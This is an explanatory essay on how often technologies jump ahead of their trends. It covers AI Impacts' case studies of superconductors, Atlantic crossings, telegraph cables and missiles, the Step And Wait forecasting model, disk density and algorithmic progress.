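### Superconductors: a jump from a straight line

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a threshold temperature. The first one, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and has a threshold of 4.2 K (degrees above absolute zero). According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record threshold reached 16 K in 1941 and 35 K in 1986. A year later, researchers found a ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, that superconducts at 93 K.

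A linear trend puts the new material 140 years ahead, while an exponential trend from 1911 to 1986 would put it only 34 years ahead. Unlike with the bridges, the linear estimate is sounder here. The record had risen by 0.39 K a year up to 1941 and by 0.42 K a year after that, which is close to a straight line on an ordinary axis. In percentage terms, growth had slowed by more than half, so a logarithmic axis would show the earlier history as a curve levelling off, with no straight line to extend.

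Theory had seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 K, and the 1986 record came from a class of ceramics that few people had expected to superconduct at all. That first ceramic was only 26 years ahead of trend, which Grace considers unremarkable in such an uneven series, and the big jump came from the second ceramic. Afterwards the record followed a new trend, rising by an average of 5.7 K a year to above 130 K by 1993.

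### Famous advances without a jump

Some famous inventions barely changed the trends that AI Impacts checked. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in US deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in how much cotton a worker could clean, but the data are poor, and two obscure earlier gins seem to have been much further ahead. Particle accelerators and long-distance telecommunications improved enormously without any jump of more than ten years.

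Two of the smooth cases come from AI. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while no earlier entrant had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of trend when progress is measured by the error rate, four years by the logarithm of the error rate, and six years by 1 divided by the error rate. The contest had only two earlier years of results, too few to show which scale is best.

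This is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary advance. At the past rate on a linear scale, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead, so any entry could barely have reached the threshold that works for bridges and ships.

Computer chess has a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. From 1984 to 2018, the top rating rose steadily, with no jump equal to ten years of progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress, partly because the association moved to faster computers just as a strong new program appeared. According to Adrien (2024), the top rating was still rising in a straight line in November 2024, and the two leading programs, one a neural network and the other based mainly on brute-force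 search, were only four points apart.

The straightness of the trend depends partly on the unit. The association uses Elo ratings, in which a given gap in points always implies the same odds between two players. A gain of 120 points roughly doubles a program's odds against a given opponent, whether the program starts from 1,500 or 3,000. Elo is therefore a logarithmic measure of the odds, and a straight line in Elo points on a linear axis shows exponential growth in the odds of winning.

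### How common jumps are

AI Impacts acknowledges that its researchers went looking for jumps and that its cases are heavily skewed towards large ones. It therefore offers the results only as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends. However, some of the trends covered only part of a technology's history, so the researchers may have missed jumps in other years. Grace also reports that many jumps turned up where nobody was specifically looking.

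The base rate is an upper limit, and it also depends on what is counted. All the figures below are for robust jumps of more than 100 years.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many trends had at least one? | 32% |
| How many case studies had at least one? | 43% |
| How many new data points were such jumps? | 1.4% |
| How often did one happen in a given trend? | 0.1% a year |
| How much of a trend's total progress came from them? | 14% |

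The share is higher for case studies than for trends because the 12 trends with such a jump belong to nine of the 21 cases. Several trends overlap, so the 38 are not independent tests. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser broke the record in three measures of height, and the first non-stop flight counts in both the passenger and military payload trends.

These rates help explain an apparent contradiction. AI Impacts introduces an article on AI on its website by mentioning an "extremely low base rate for all technologies", while Grace concluded from the survey that jumps were more common than expected. At 0.1% a year, a given trend has about a 3% chance of a large robust jump over the next 30 years, but a far higher chance of at least one over centuries of history. The annual rate is uncertain. The 0.1% figure averages the rates of the individual trends, and pooling all the years of all the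 trends instead gives about 0.02%, mostly because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any data.

The 14% is an average of very different cases. In 26 of the 38 trends, none of the progress came from a large robust jump. In explosive power by weight, a single bomb accounts for almost all the progress in absolute terms and about 85% on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can matter a great deal for a single trend, but it makes little difference to the average across all the trends, which is 16% on a logarithmic scale.

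A second objection is that some of the jumps may exist only because a researcher chose the wrong shape of trend. Of the trends that Grace classified by shape, ten looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. The 20 that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. Irregular trends may really jump more often, but a jump can also make a trend look irregular, and a line fitted to an irregular trend is more likely to miss the next point. The robustness judgement is meant to remove such cases and removes many, but the bridge and the *Great Eastern* both passed it.

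### Describing the past or predicting it

People who disagree about the right trend may be answering different questions. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, Korzekwa (2020), who worked on the project, distinguishes between describing how a technology progressed and asking how well a forecaster at the time would have done. Before transatlantic flight, for example, nobody could tell whether steamships were getting faster linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, so a historian can say that steamships would have needed about 500 years to match the first flight. A forecaster who had assumed exponential progress would have been off by far fewer years.

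Forecasters also lacked some of the information in a chart and had some that it omits. Builders on one continent may not have heard of records on another, and wartime governments kept their weapons research secret. Plausibly, nobody in 1945 knew the full state of both the American and German nuclear programmes. But people close to a project could anticipate advances that past data didn't show. Once engineers had built a poor telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the useful question was when someone would pay for a normal one, and forecasters could not answer that by extrapolating from past message speeds.

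Korzekwa prefers description for now because it is easier to check, easier to compare across technologies and doesn't require inventing a hypothetical forecaster. The project's method falls between the two. It estimates each trend only from earlier points, as a forecaster would, but those points come from records that historians assembled much later. For the bridge, an analyst who only had data up to 1929 could reasonably have chosen either trend, because the evidence for the exponential one came afterwards.

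### A count of 50 technologies

Sempere tried to reduce the bias towards jumpy cases by taking 50 technologies from a list of histories on Wikipedia, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged whether it had plausibly jumped, answering yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, printing, radar, aluminium and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. He reasoned that if a stricter test confirmed a third of those 12, about 8% of technologies would have a large and robust jump, a quarter of the AI Impacts figure.

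Sempere's sample is better than that of AI Impacts, but the measurements are much weaker. He measured no trends and used no fixed metric. For cars, for instance, he counted a jump in the speed of production, while for petroleum he counted the point around 1850 when its use began to grow rapidly. The one-third in his stricter estimate is a guess, and he suspected that his own interest in jumps would lead him to find too many.

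In a later online debate about AI, participants kept mentioning a 5% chance of a sudden leap, and Sempere objected that his base rate was much higher. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history. But the debate concerned a jump at one point, when AI first reached roughly human-level ability, which must be less likely. Shah also expected fewer jumps in a field where many people were already working hard, because they would have found the easy gains. He added that no one could point to a likely cause of such a jump in AI, and that the leap under discussion was far larger than most of those on Sempere's list.

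Shah then went through the 12 big jumps. He accepted about seven as jumps of some kind, though he regarded several, such as the first aeroplane, as new abilities rather than leaps in something people had already been improving. Seven out of 50 would be 14%. He doubted the petroleum case because the use of any superior product rises quickly when it replaces an older one. He suggested that a better test would be whether people suddenly became much better at heating their homes or travelling long distances.

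The transistor shows how much depends on such a choice. Sempere proposed the MOSFET, the type of transistor that later made modern chips possible, as a candidate for a jump. Shah pointed out that it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and its advantages took decades of work to emerge. Another participant noted that the trend in Nordhaus's cost data barely changed when engineers invented the MOSFET in 1959.

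## Crossing the Atlantic by ship, cable, aircraft and missile

The four Atlantic jumps in the AI Impacts survey are in the speeds of passengers, 140-character messages and military payloads. Ships held all three records until 1858, when the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried messages faster. Passengers and payloads continued to have the same record speed until the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957. Speeds are averages over the whole crossing, in knots (one knot is about 1.15 miles an hour). For a telegram, the speed is the distance divided by the time it took to send.

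### The four jumps on two trends

AI Impacts measured all four jumps against linear trends. The last column of the table applies the exponential formula to the same records.

| Event | Metric | Record before and after, knots | Factor | Size in years, linear trend | Size in years, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First telegraph cable, 1858 | Message | 14 to 455 | 32 | 2,085 | about 200 |
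| Second telegraph cable, 1866 | Message | 455 to 35,400 | 78 | 1,335 | about 12 |
| First non-stop flight, 1919 | Passenger and payload | 26 to 106 | 4 | 351 | about 100 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Payload | 288 to about 10,000 | 35 | about 500 | about 28 |

The second cable improved on the record by a larger factor than the first, but it was fewer years ahead of both the linear and exponential trends. This is because the past trend by 1866 included the first cable, which had raised the average gain since 1841 from 0.2 knots a year to about 26. Nearly all of that gain came from one event, so neither a straight line nor an exponential describes the trend well. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the first cable lasted only six weeks. If it had failed before carrying a message, the second cable would have been more than 160,000 years ahead of the linear trend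 for ships, or about 450 years ahead of the exponential one.

The size of the missile's jump in speed is also uncertain, because the trend before it rests on a few aircraft records between 1937 and 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the R-7 averaged at least 5,000 knots and more likely 10,000. It argues that the jump must exceed 100 years of progress, since a missile slow enough for a smaller jump could not have crossed the ocean. That argument assumes a linear trend, and even 10,000 knots is less than 30 years ahead of an exponential one.

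The survey also lists a jump of 1,465 years for Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, but Grace did not count it as robust. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* suggests that the first voyage was unusually slow and that the crew had learned from it. The group did not look for jumps between 1493 and 1841. Its fastest known crossings for that period come from a database of slave voyages, and the data may contain errors.

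### How steady progress makes a jump

An aircraft could not enter the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, however fast it was over shorter distances. Airspeed did not jump in 1919. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, in 1903. Ocean liners reached that speed in 1909. Grace therefore estimates that a Wright Flyer with enough range to cross the Atlantic would have been only about six years ahead of ships, too few to count as a jump. This estimate favours the aircraft, because it compares the aircraft's top speed with a liner's average over thousands of miles. If both were measured the same way, the Wright Flyer would probably not have been ahead at all.

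Ships gained about 0.22 knots a year between 1841 and 1909. Between the Wright Flyer and the bomber that John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in 1919, aircraft gained about 5.2 knots a year. The size of the eventual jump depended on how long aircraft had to wait:

size in years = lead at the start + (yearly gain of aircraft / yearly gain of ships − 1) × years of waiting.

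The lead was six years in 1903, and each further year of waiting added about 22 years to the jump. After fifteen and a half years, the jump had grown to about 350 years. The record would still have jumped even if both technologies had improved by the same amount every month.

The range of aircraft was growing quickly too. Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in October 1905, Henry Farman flew 146 miles in 1909, and in February 1914 Karl Ingold flew 1,056 miles without landing, at an average of 56 knots, more than twice the speed of the fastest liner. If the Atlantic had been 1,000 miles wide, an aircraft could have taken the record that year, about 130 years ahead of ships instead of 351. The width of the ocean and the First World War both helped determine the size of the jump. The *Daily Mail* suspended its £10,000 prize for a non-stop crossing during the war.

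An American flying boat crossed in stages a few weeks before Alcock and Brown, but it took more than ten days, whereas the liner *Mauretania* had crossed in less than four and a half.

The telegraph had to pass a similar threshold. Telegraphs already worked on land, but they entered the Atlantic record only once a working cable crossed the ocean. AI Impacts expected such a narrow metric to make jumps more likely, because it excludes anything that carries messages only over land or short distances. A metric for messages in general would have begun to rise earlier.

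The timing of the second cable depended more on money and luck. After the first cable failed, its promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise enough capital for another attempt until 1864. The 1865 cable snapped after the crew had laid more than 1,000 miles of it. The 1866 cable worked, and Korzekwa points out that it performed about as well as other good telegraph cables of the time. The second jump was therefore large in large part because the first cable was so bad.

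### Why a missile had to arrive fast

An aircraft can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile can't, because its engines burn for only a short part of the flight and it then coasts like a thrown stone. Its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile goes farthest when launched at 45 degrees, and then

range = *v*²/*g*,

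where *v* is the launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For the 1,600 miles (2,600 km) of the shortest crossing, *v* is about 5,000 metres per second. The speed over the ground is lower by a factor of √2, which gives about 7,000 knots, the figure that Grace uses.

The fastest aircraft to have crossed the Atlantic by 1945, a Lockheed Constellation, averaged 288 knots. A ballistic missile with the same speed over the ground would have landed about 4.5 km from its launch pad. So however gradually rockets improved, the first to cross the ocean had to be about 24 times as fast as the existing record, unless aircraft had raised that record in the meantime. Even a missile that could barely make the shortest crossing would have been about 360 years ahead of the linear trend.

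Grace argues that someone watching both trends could have predicted this jump, and German wartime rocket records suggest how. AI Impacts lists a V-2 that reached a height of about 175 km in 1944. By the same simple physics, a projectile's greatest range is twice the height it reaches when fired straight up, so this rocket could have traveled about 350 km. It would have averaged about 2,500 knots over that distance, nearly nine times the Constellation's speed. Rockets were already far faster than any aircraft that could cross the Atlantic, and only their limited range kept them from crossing it too.

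The date would have been harder to predict than the speed, because the minimum speed did not depend on a trend. In 1944 the V-2 doubled the height record set in 1942. If range had continued to double every two years, a missile could have crossed the Atlantic around 1950, seven years before the R-7, but two wartime records are a very weak basis for a trend.

A fast-improving technology can thus overtake a slow-improving one in two ways. If both can already do the job, the record has an upward kink where their curves cross. If a threshold prevents the fast-improving one from doing the job until it is well ahead, the record jumps. A forecaster who plots only the record sees no warning in either case, because the new technology does not appear on the chart until it holds the record.

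### The cables on two axes

The first cable's jump almost disappears on the project's chart of message speeds, so the chart must have a linear axis. The first cable's speed of 455 knots is only 1.3% of the second's 35,400 knots. On a linear chart 15 centimetres tall, the first cable and all the ships before it fit into the bottom 2 millimetres.

A logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000 knots gives a very different picture:

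| Change in the record | Share of height, ordinary axis | Share of height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Steamships, 1841–56 | 0.01% | 2% |
| First cable, 1858 | 1.2% | 30% |
| Second cable, 1866 | 99% | 38% |

(The ordinary axis runs from zero to the second cable's speed.)

Both cables now stand out as large steps. This agrees with Korzekwa, who describes the second cable as nearly as large an advance over the first as the first was over ships. The first cable soon broke, which neither axis shows.

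The passenger series shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, raised the record by 549 knots in 1973, to 1,035, and an American SR-71 spy plane reached 1,569 knots a year later. On an ordinary axis ending at the SR-71's speed, Concorde's jump takes up 35% of the height and the 1919 flight's only 5%. On a logarithmic axis, the 1919 jump is almost twice as tall as Concorde's. Measured in years, the difference is much larger, at 351 for the 1919 flight and 19 for Concorde, because Concorde's jump is measured against a trend that was already rising by about 16 knots a year. AI Impacts found no records for the 15 years before Concorde, but calculates that a plausible missing one would leave Concorde's jump at about 20 years.

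### Steamships in hindsight

The size of the 1919 flight's lead depends on the trend in steamship speeds, which looked different at the time. The steamship record rose by about 0.11 knots a year between 1856 and 1884, and by about 0.35 knots a year between 1884 and 1909. Anyone who plotted those figures would have seen a curve bending upwards and could reasonably have chosen an exponential trend, which puts the flight about 100 years ahead.

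Later voyages make the exponential trend hard to defend. Shipping Wonders of the World's *The Blue Riband of the Atlantic* reports that the *Mauretania*'s 1909 record of 26 knots stood for twenty years. The exponential trend implied nearly 34 knots by 1929, and the linear trend about 30. Both were too high, but the linear trend was closer, which supports Korzekwa's choice of it for his estimate of about 500 years.

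His figure doesn't match the survey's 351 years, although both are linear estimates, and he gives no calculation that would explain the gap. The direction of the change is still clear. In hindsight, the flight looks at least three times as far ahead as it would have to a forecaster who trusted the exponential.

For comparison, in *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere found about four jumps in the time needed to circle the globe when he extended past progress linearly, but he thought an exponential or hyperbolic curve fit more naturally. He was most confident about the jump in 1931, when aircraft replaced ships and trains, which he estimated at 11 years by one method and 40.5 by another. By the first method, the first cosmonaut was only a year away from the predicted time. Aircraft can stop for fuel on a trip round the world, so range is less of a barrier than on a non-stop crossing. This may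 partly explain why the jump was smaller, although the different methods could also account for much of the difference.

### Long messages and slow launches

AI Impacts admits that its choice of a 140-character message was somewhat arbitrary, and the result for the first cable depends on that choice. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President James Buchanan took 16 hours to send. At that rate, a 140-character message of about 25 words would take four hours. A steamship took nine or ten days to carry a letter of any length, so Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

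| Length of message | Time by the first cable, at the rate of the Queen's message | Compared with a ship |
|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 4 hours | Far faster |
| 500 words | 3.4 days | Nearly three times as fast |
| 1,400 words | 9.5 days | About the same |
| 3,000 words | 20 days | Less than half as fast |

For a 500-word message, the jump would have been roughly 120 years of progress on the linear trend for ships. The message length at which the cable stopped being faster than a ship is uncertain because the cable's speed varied. Its signals were weak, and operators had to confirm and repeat parts of each message. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that Buchanan's 149-word reply took only 10 hours. At that rate, the cable would have beaten a ship for messages of up to about 3,400 words.

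The history looks much smoother when the metric includes capacity as well as speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in the bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies the rate at which a system carries information by the distance it covers. That series begins in 1840, so it covers the period of both cables. Total bandwidth across the Atlantic shows no jump either, but that series starts in 1956, too late to show whether there was one in 1858. The group has warned since 2023 that the page contains uncorrected errors, which it thinks are unlikely to change the conclusion.

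The payload metric also leaves out launch preparation time. Grace estimates that the missile cut the journey between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, preparing an R-7 for launch took up to 20 hours. A bomber that was ready to take off could therefore have arrived before an unprepared missile ordered to fire at the same time.

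## Progress in steps and waits in lamps, disks and displays

The Atlantic records stayed flat for years and then jumped. The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis think most technologies improve in similar steps, separated by flat periods. In 2005 they studied 14 technologies and found little sign of the single S-curve that many textbooks describe. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2010), they report that gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years while arc-discharge lamps overtook them. Gas-discharge lamps then regained the lead with one large improvement.

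### The Step And Wait model

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this view into a forecasting model and tested it on 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, computer memory, displays, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They chose one metric for each market, such as light per watt for lamps and pixels per square inch for displays, and recorded the best product on sale each year. If a later source confirmed that a record still stood, they carried it forward as a flat line. If the record had changed at some unknown date, they left the years in between blank. They had data for 804 of a possible 901 years, counted across all the technologies.

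The model makes two forecasts for each technology: how long the wait for the next improvement will be, and how large the improvement will be. Each forecast has its own probability distribution, and both also draw on the history of the other technologies. In the model's simplest form, the expected size of the next step is

next step = *w* × (the technology's own average step) + (1 − *w*) × (the typical step of all technologies),

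with *w* = *n*/(*n* + *c*).

Here *n* is the number of steps the technology has taken, and *c* is a constant estimated from the data. A new technology has taken no steps, so *w* is zero and the forecast depends entirely on the other technologies. As steps accumulate, the technology's own record gets more weight. The forecast of the waiting time works the same way. Step sizes are in natural logarithms, so a step of 0.35 multiplies performance by about 1.4.

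### A five-year test

Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each series, 2005 to 2009, and compared the model's forecasts for those years with forecasts from eight other methods. They then repeated the test with five added variables: the year a technology entered the market, its order of entry, the number of competing technologies, the number of earlier steps and the average earlier wait. The table gives the median error for four of the methods, in natural logarithms.

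| Forecasting method | Without added variables | With added variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Without the added variables, the exponential trend typically missed by a factor of about 1.6. Assuming that nothing would change did much better, with a factor of 1.27, and Step And Wait was only slightly better, at 1.22. The added variables reduced Step And Wait's typical miss to a factor of 1.14.

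This is a poor result for exponential trends, but the stepped shape of progress may not be the only reason. In the exponential curves that Sood and colleagues fitted, the median technology improved at a logarithmic rate of 0.13 a year. If it had continued at that pace, a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 0.13 after one year and 0.65 after five, or 0.39 on average. Its actual median error was 0.24. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the technologies progressed more slowly than usual in those five years, which would have worsened any forecast that extended their past growth.

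The advantage of Step And Wait also depends on how the error is measured. As a percentage of the logarithmic performance level, its median error was 5% without the added variables and 7% with them. The median error for a forecast of no change was 6%, so that forecast beat the full model by this measure.

With the added variables, Step And Wait gave the best forecast, or tied for it, for ten of the 25 technologies. For five of those ten its error was zero, almost certainly because the technology did not change for five years and the model predicted no step. A forecast of no change would have been just as good. For fibre-optic cables, one of the fastest-improving technologies, Step And Wait was off by a factor of about 3.4, compared with 2.2 for the exponential trend.

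Five years is a short test for slow technologies. If a lamp improves once every 20 years, about three in four five-year periods contain no improvement, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Over 20 years, the same forecast would nearly always be wrong. For some newer technologies, the problem was too little data. Three of the 25 entered the market in 2002 or later, so the models had at most three years of history to learn from. Other forecasters treat irregular progress as a random walk around a trend instead of modeling individual steps and waits.

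More recent technologies improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them, while technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps, with longer waits. Sood and colleagues suggest that rival technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers. Their data don't include research spending, so they could not check this directly.

### When stairs look like a line

Step size and waiting time together determine how smooth a curve looks. The table gives the model's averages for six technologies.

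| Technology | Improvement at each step | Average wait | Steps in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1.1-fold | 19.7 years | 2.5 |
| Optical discs | 3.6-fold | 10.8 years | 5 |
| Car batteries (galvanic cells) | 1.4-fold | 5.7 years | 9 |
| LED lamps | 1.4-fold | 3.6 years | 14 |
| Liquid-crystal displays | 1.6-fold | 3.3 years | 15 |
| Magnetic storage | 1.4-fold | 1.25 years | 40 |

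Magnetic storage, LED lamps and car batteries all improve about 1.4-fold at each step, but magnetic storage does so every 15 months and batteries take nearly six years. Over 70 years, magnetic storage would improve in about 56 steps. On a logarithmic chart 15 centimetres tall and wide, each step would be less than 3 millimetres high and wide, and the steps would merge into a line. Zooming in on any five years would show four separate steps.

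Incandescent lamps would take only three or four steps in the same 70 years. On a chart scaled to the lamps alone, each step takes up more than a quarter of the height. But magnetic storage gained more than eight powers of ten over 70 years. On a chart scaled to fit that gain, each lamp step is less than a millimetre tall, so the lamps would seem never to have improved.

The averages are model estimates and don't always match the observed growth. For fibre-optic cables, they imply a logarithmic rate of 1.16 a year, while an exponential curve fitted to the same data gives 0.44. The published table also has two labels swapped, so printers appear under data transfer and cables under printers.

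### Launch dates and laboratory progress

A data series that tracks the best product on sale stays flat between launches, even if engineers make progress every week. Suppose a laboratory's magnetic storage improves smoothly at a logarithmic rate of 0.28 a year and the company launches a new product every 15 months. Each product would be 1.4 times as good as the last, and the published record would have exactly the steps and waits that the model detected. We can't tell from the data whether the technology itself advanced in steps or only the products on sale did. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no minor improvements between steps.

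Recent hard drives show how far laboratory results can be ahead of products. In March 2026 the disk maker Seagate (2026) announced drives that store a little over 4 terabytes on each disk. In a talk the same month, *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, Trantham (2026) presented Seagate laboratory demonstrations of up to 7 terabytes a disk. A chart of laboratory results would have passed 4 terabytes earlier than a chart of products, and would probably have more and smaller steps.

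This objection is weaker for slow technologies. A manufacturer is unlikely to hold back a better light bulb for 20 years to suit its launch schedule, so the long flat stretches in lighting probably reflect a real lack of progress or a lack of interest in that metric.

### Disk density and Kryder's law

Areal density, the number of bits that a disk stores per square inch, is the best-documented of these records. The first disk drive, in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch. A 1971 drive stored 780,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*. The table gives the growth rates since then, and its dates for the new components come from Tom's Hardware.

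| Period | Growth a year | Logarithmic rate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–71 | 50% | 0.41 | First generations of drives |
| 1971–91 | 25% | 0.22 | Refinement of mature components |
| 1991–97 | 60% | 0.47 | More sensitive (magnetoresistive) read heads |
| 1997–2003 | 100% | 0.69 | Still more sensitive heads, new disk coatings |
| 2012–25 | 8.5% | 0.08 | Existing recording method near its limit |

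Tom's Hardware can't be right to apply the 25% rate to the whole period from 1956 to the early 1990s. Together, the first four rates in the table imply a gain of about 41 million-fold by 2003, close to the 35 million-fold shown on a well-known chart by Grochowski (2003) of IBM. If the rate had been 25% from 1956 until the early 1990s, the gain by 2003 would have been less than 3 million-fold.

The new read heads appear as kinks on a logarithmic chart, and no single product stands out as a jump. Step And Wait cannot forecast a kink, because it predicts that a technology's future steps will be much like its past ones unless one of the added variables changes.

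Kryder's law extended the growth rate of the fastest of these periods to the whole history of disks. Named after Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer, it holds that disk density has grown 1,000-fold every 10.5 years since disks were introduced, or doubled about every 13 months. Growth came close to that rate only in the years around 2000. Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage had doubled every 28 months on average. Density rose about a billion-fold from 1956 to 2025, which gives the same average.

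Kryder's law soon failed as a forecast. Density was 380 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch in 2008, according to *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn of IBM. It had reached about 2,130 by 2025, according to *Data Storage Trends*, by Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), also of IBM. Density therefore grew 5.6-fold in 17 years, whereas Kryder's law implied growth of about 72,000-fold.

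The recent average of 8.5% a year hides a long wait and a large step. In April 2014, Seagate announced the first commercial drive with 1,000 gigabits per square inch, according to the trade publication StorageNewsletter. StorageNewsletter's *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?* found that seven years later the largest drives on the market had only about 1,130 to 1,150. In 2023, the existing recording method was near its limit of about 1,200, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*. Manufacturers had kept raising capacity mainly by fitting more and slightly larger disks into each drive. Heat-assisted recording, which briefly heats each spot on the disk as it writes, then helped raise the record to 2,130 by 2025.

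If density had kept growing at the 2% a year of 2014–23, this 1.8-fold step would have put it about 26 years ahead of trend. The museum gives a rate of 40% a year for the decades before 2010, and at that rate the step, which took two years, was slightly less than two years' normal progress. The several sources for these figures may not measure density in exactly the same way, but no plausible correction would close the gap between the two comparisons.

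### Rare, large improvements in algorithms

A better algorithm, or step-by-step method for a computer to follow, is available as soon as someone publishes it, without waiting for a factory or a launch schedule. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family solves one problem exactly, such as sorting a list. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of operations grew more slowly with the size of the problem. Families averaged 1.44 such improvements after their first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent improvements" with the smooth progress of hardware.

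One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum, a task that comes up in genetics. The first method, in 1977, needed about *n*³ operations for a list of *n* numbers. By 1982, three improvements had reduced this to *n*. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold reduction. The table shows how these improvements would look on a chart of relative speed.

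| Change in operations | Factor | Share of height, logarithmic axis | Share of height, ordinary axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*³ to *n*² | 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| *n*² to *n* log *n* | about 50,000 | 39% | 5% |
| *n* log *n* to *n* | about 20 | 11% | 95% |

The smallest of the three improvements takes up nearly all of the ordinary axis because it came last. The line has been flat on both axes since 1982 and will stay flat, although Step And Wait always predicts another step. Any method has to look at every number in the list at least once, so the number of operations can't grow more slowly than *n*.

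Many other families may have reached their limits too. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 64% of algorithms were already optimal in this sense. A later paper from the same research group puts the share of problems at around half. Rome and colleagues studied the memory that algorithms need and found even fewer steps, with nearly 80% of families making no such improvement since their first algorithm. Where memory use did fall, it generally improved faster than the speed of memory chips, which rose about 3% a year.

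### Algorithms compared with hardware

To compare algorithms with hardware, Sherry and Thompson converted each algorithm family's total gain into an average yearly rate. They measured hardware progress by processor performance on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size | Median improvement a year | Families that outpaced hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
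| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The averages hide large differences between the families. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. These very high rates are averages that spread sudden gains over decades and make them look like steady progress. For example, building optimal binary search trees, a structure for looking up data, took exponential time until 1971, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth found a practical method. Hu and Tucker found an even faster one the same year, and no exact method has beaten it since.

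Counting operations leaves out constant factors, so an algorithm that looks better in theory can be useless in practice. The fastest known methods for multiplying matrices, for example, have enormous constants. Sherry and Thompson worked out the actual number of steps, with constants included, for 65% of the families and found nearly the same gains. They warn that the families they could not check may be the complicated ones.

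Approximate algorithms allow gains that exact ones can't, but these gains are just as uneven. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) examined 118 problems in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* and found no noticeable speed-up in 85% to 90% of them. Several of the others gained more than 1,000% a year, and very few fell in between. One of the problems with large gains is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took the equivalent of 136 years on one processor. An approximate method can find a route through up to 100,000 stops in minutes, and that route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

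Grace had earlier found much smoother progress. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her 2013 review of areas including chess, Go and physics simulations, in which better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". She cautioned that the areas she reviewed were probably progressing faster than most.

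The two findings are compatible because they use different metrics. A chess program gets stronger through hundreds of small changes, each of which can raise its rating. None of those changes would count for Sherry and Thompson, who excluded such benchmarks because the problems have no exact definition or no provably best answer. Their metric counts only theoretical breakthroughs, so it was bound to rise in steps. It is a good guide to how often breakthroughs happen, but Grace's metric is closer to what users experience.

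### How one invention can look like a steady trend

The gain from a better algorithm usually depends on the size of the problem. Reducing the number of operations from *n*² to *n* makes a calculation *n* times as fast, so the gain is 1,000-fold for a problem of size 1,000 and a million-fold for one of size a million. If people double the size of their problems every year, the gain also doubles every year without any further invention, so a single invention appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

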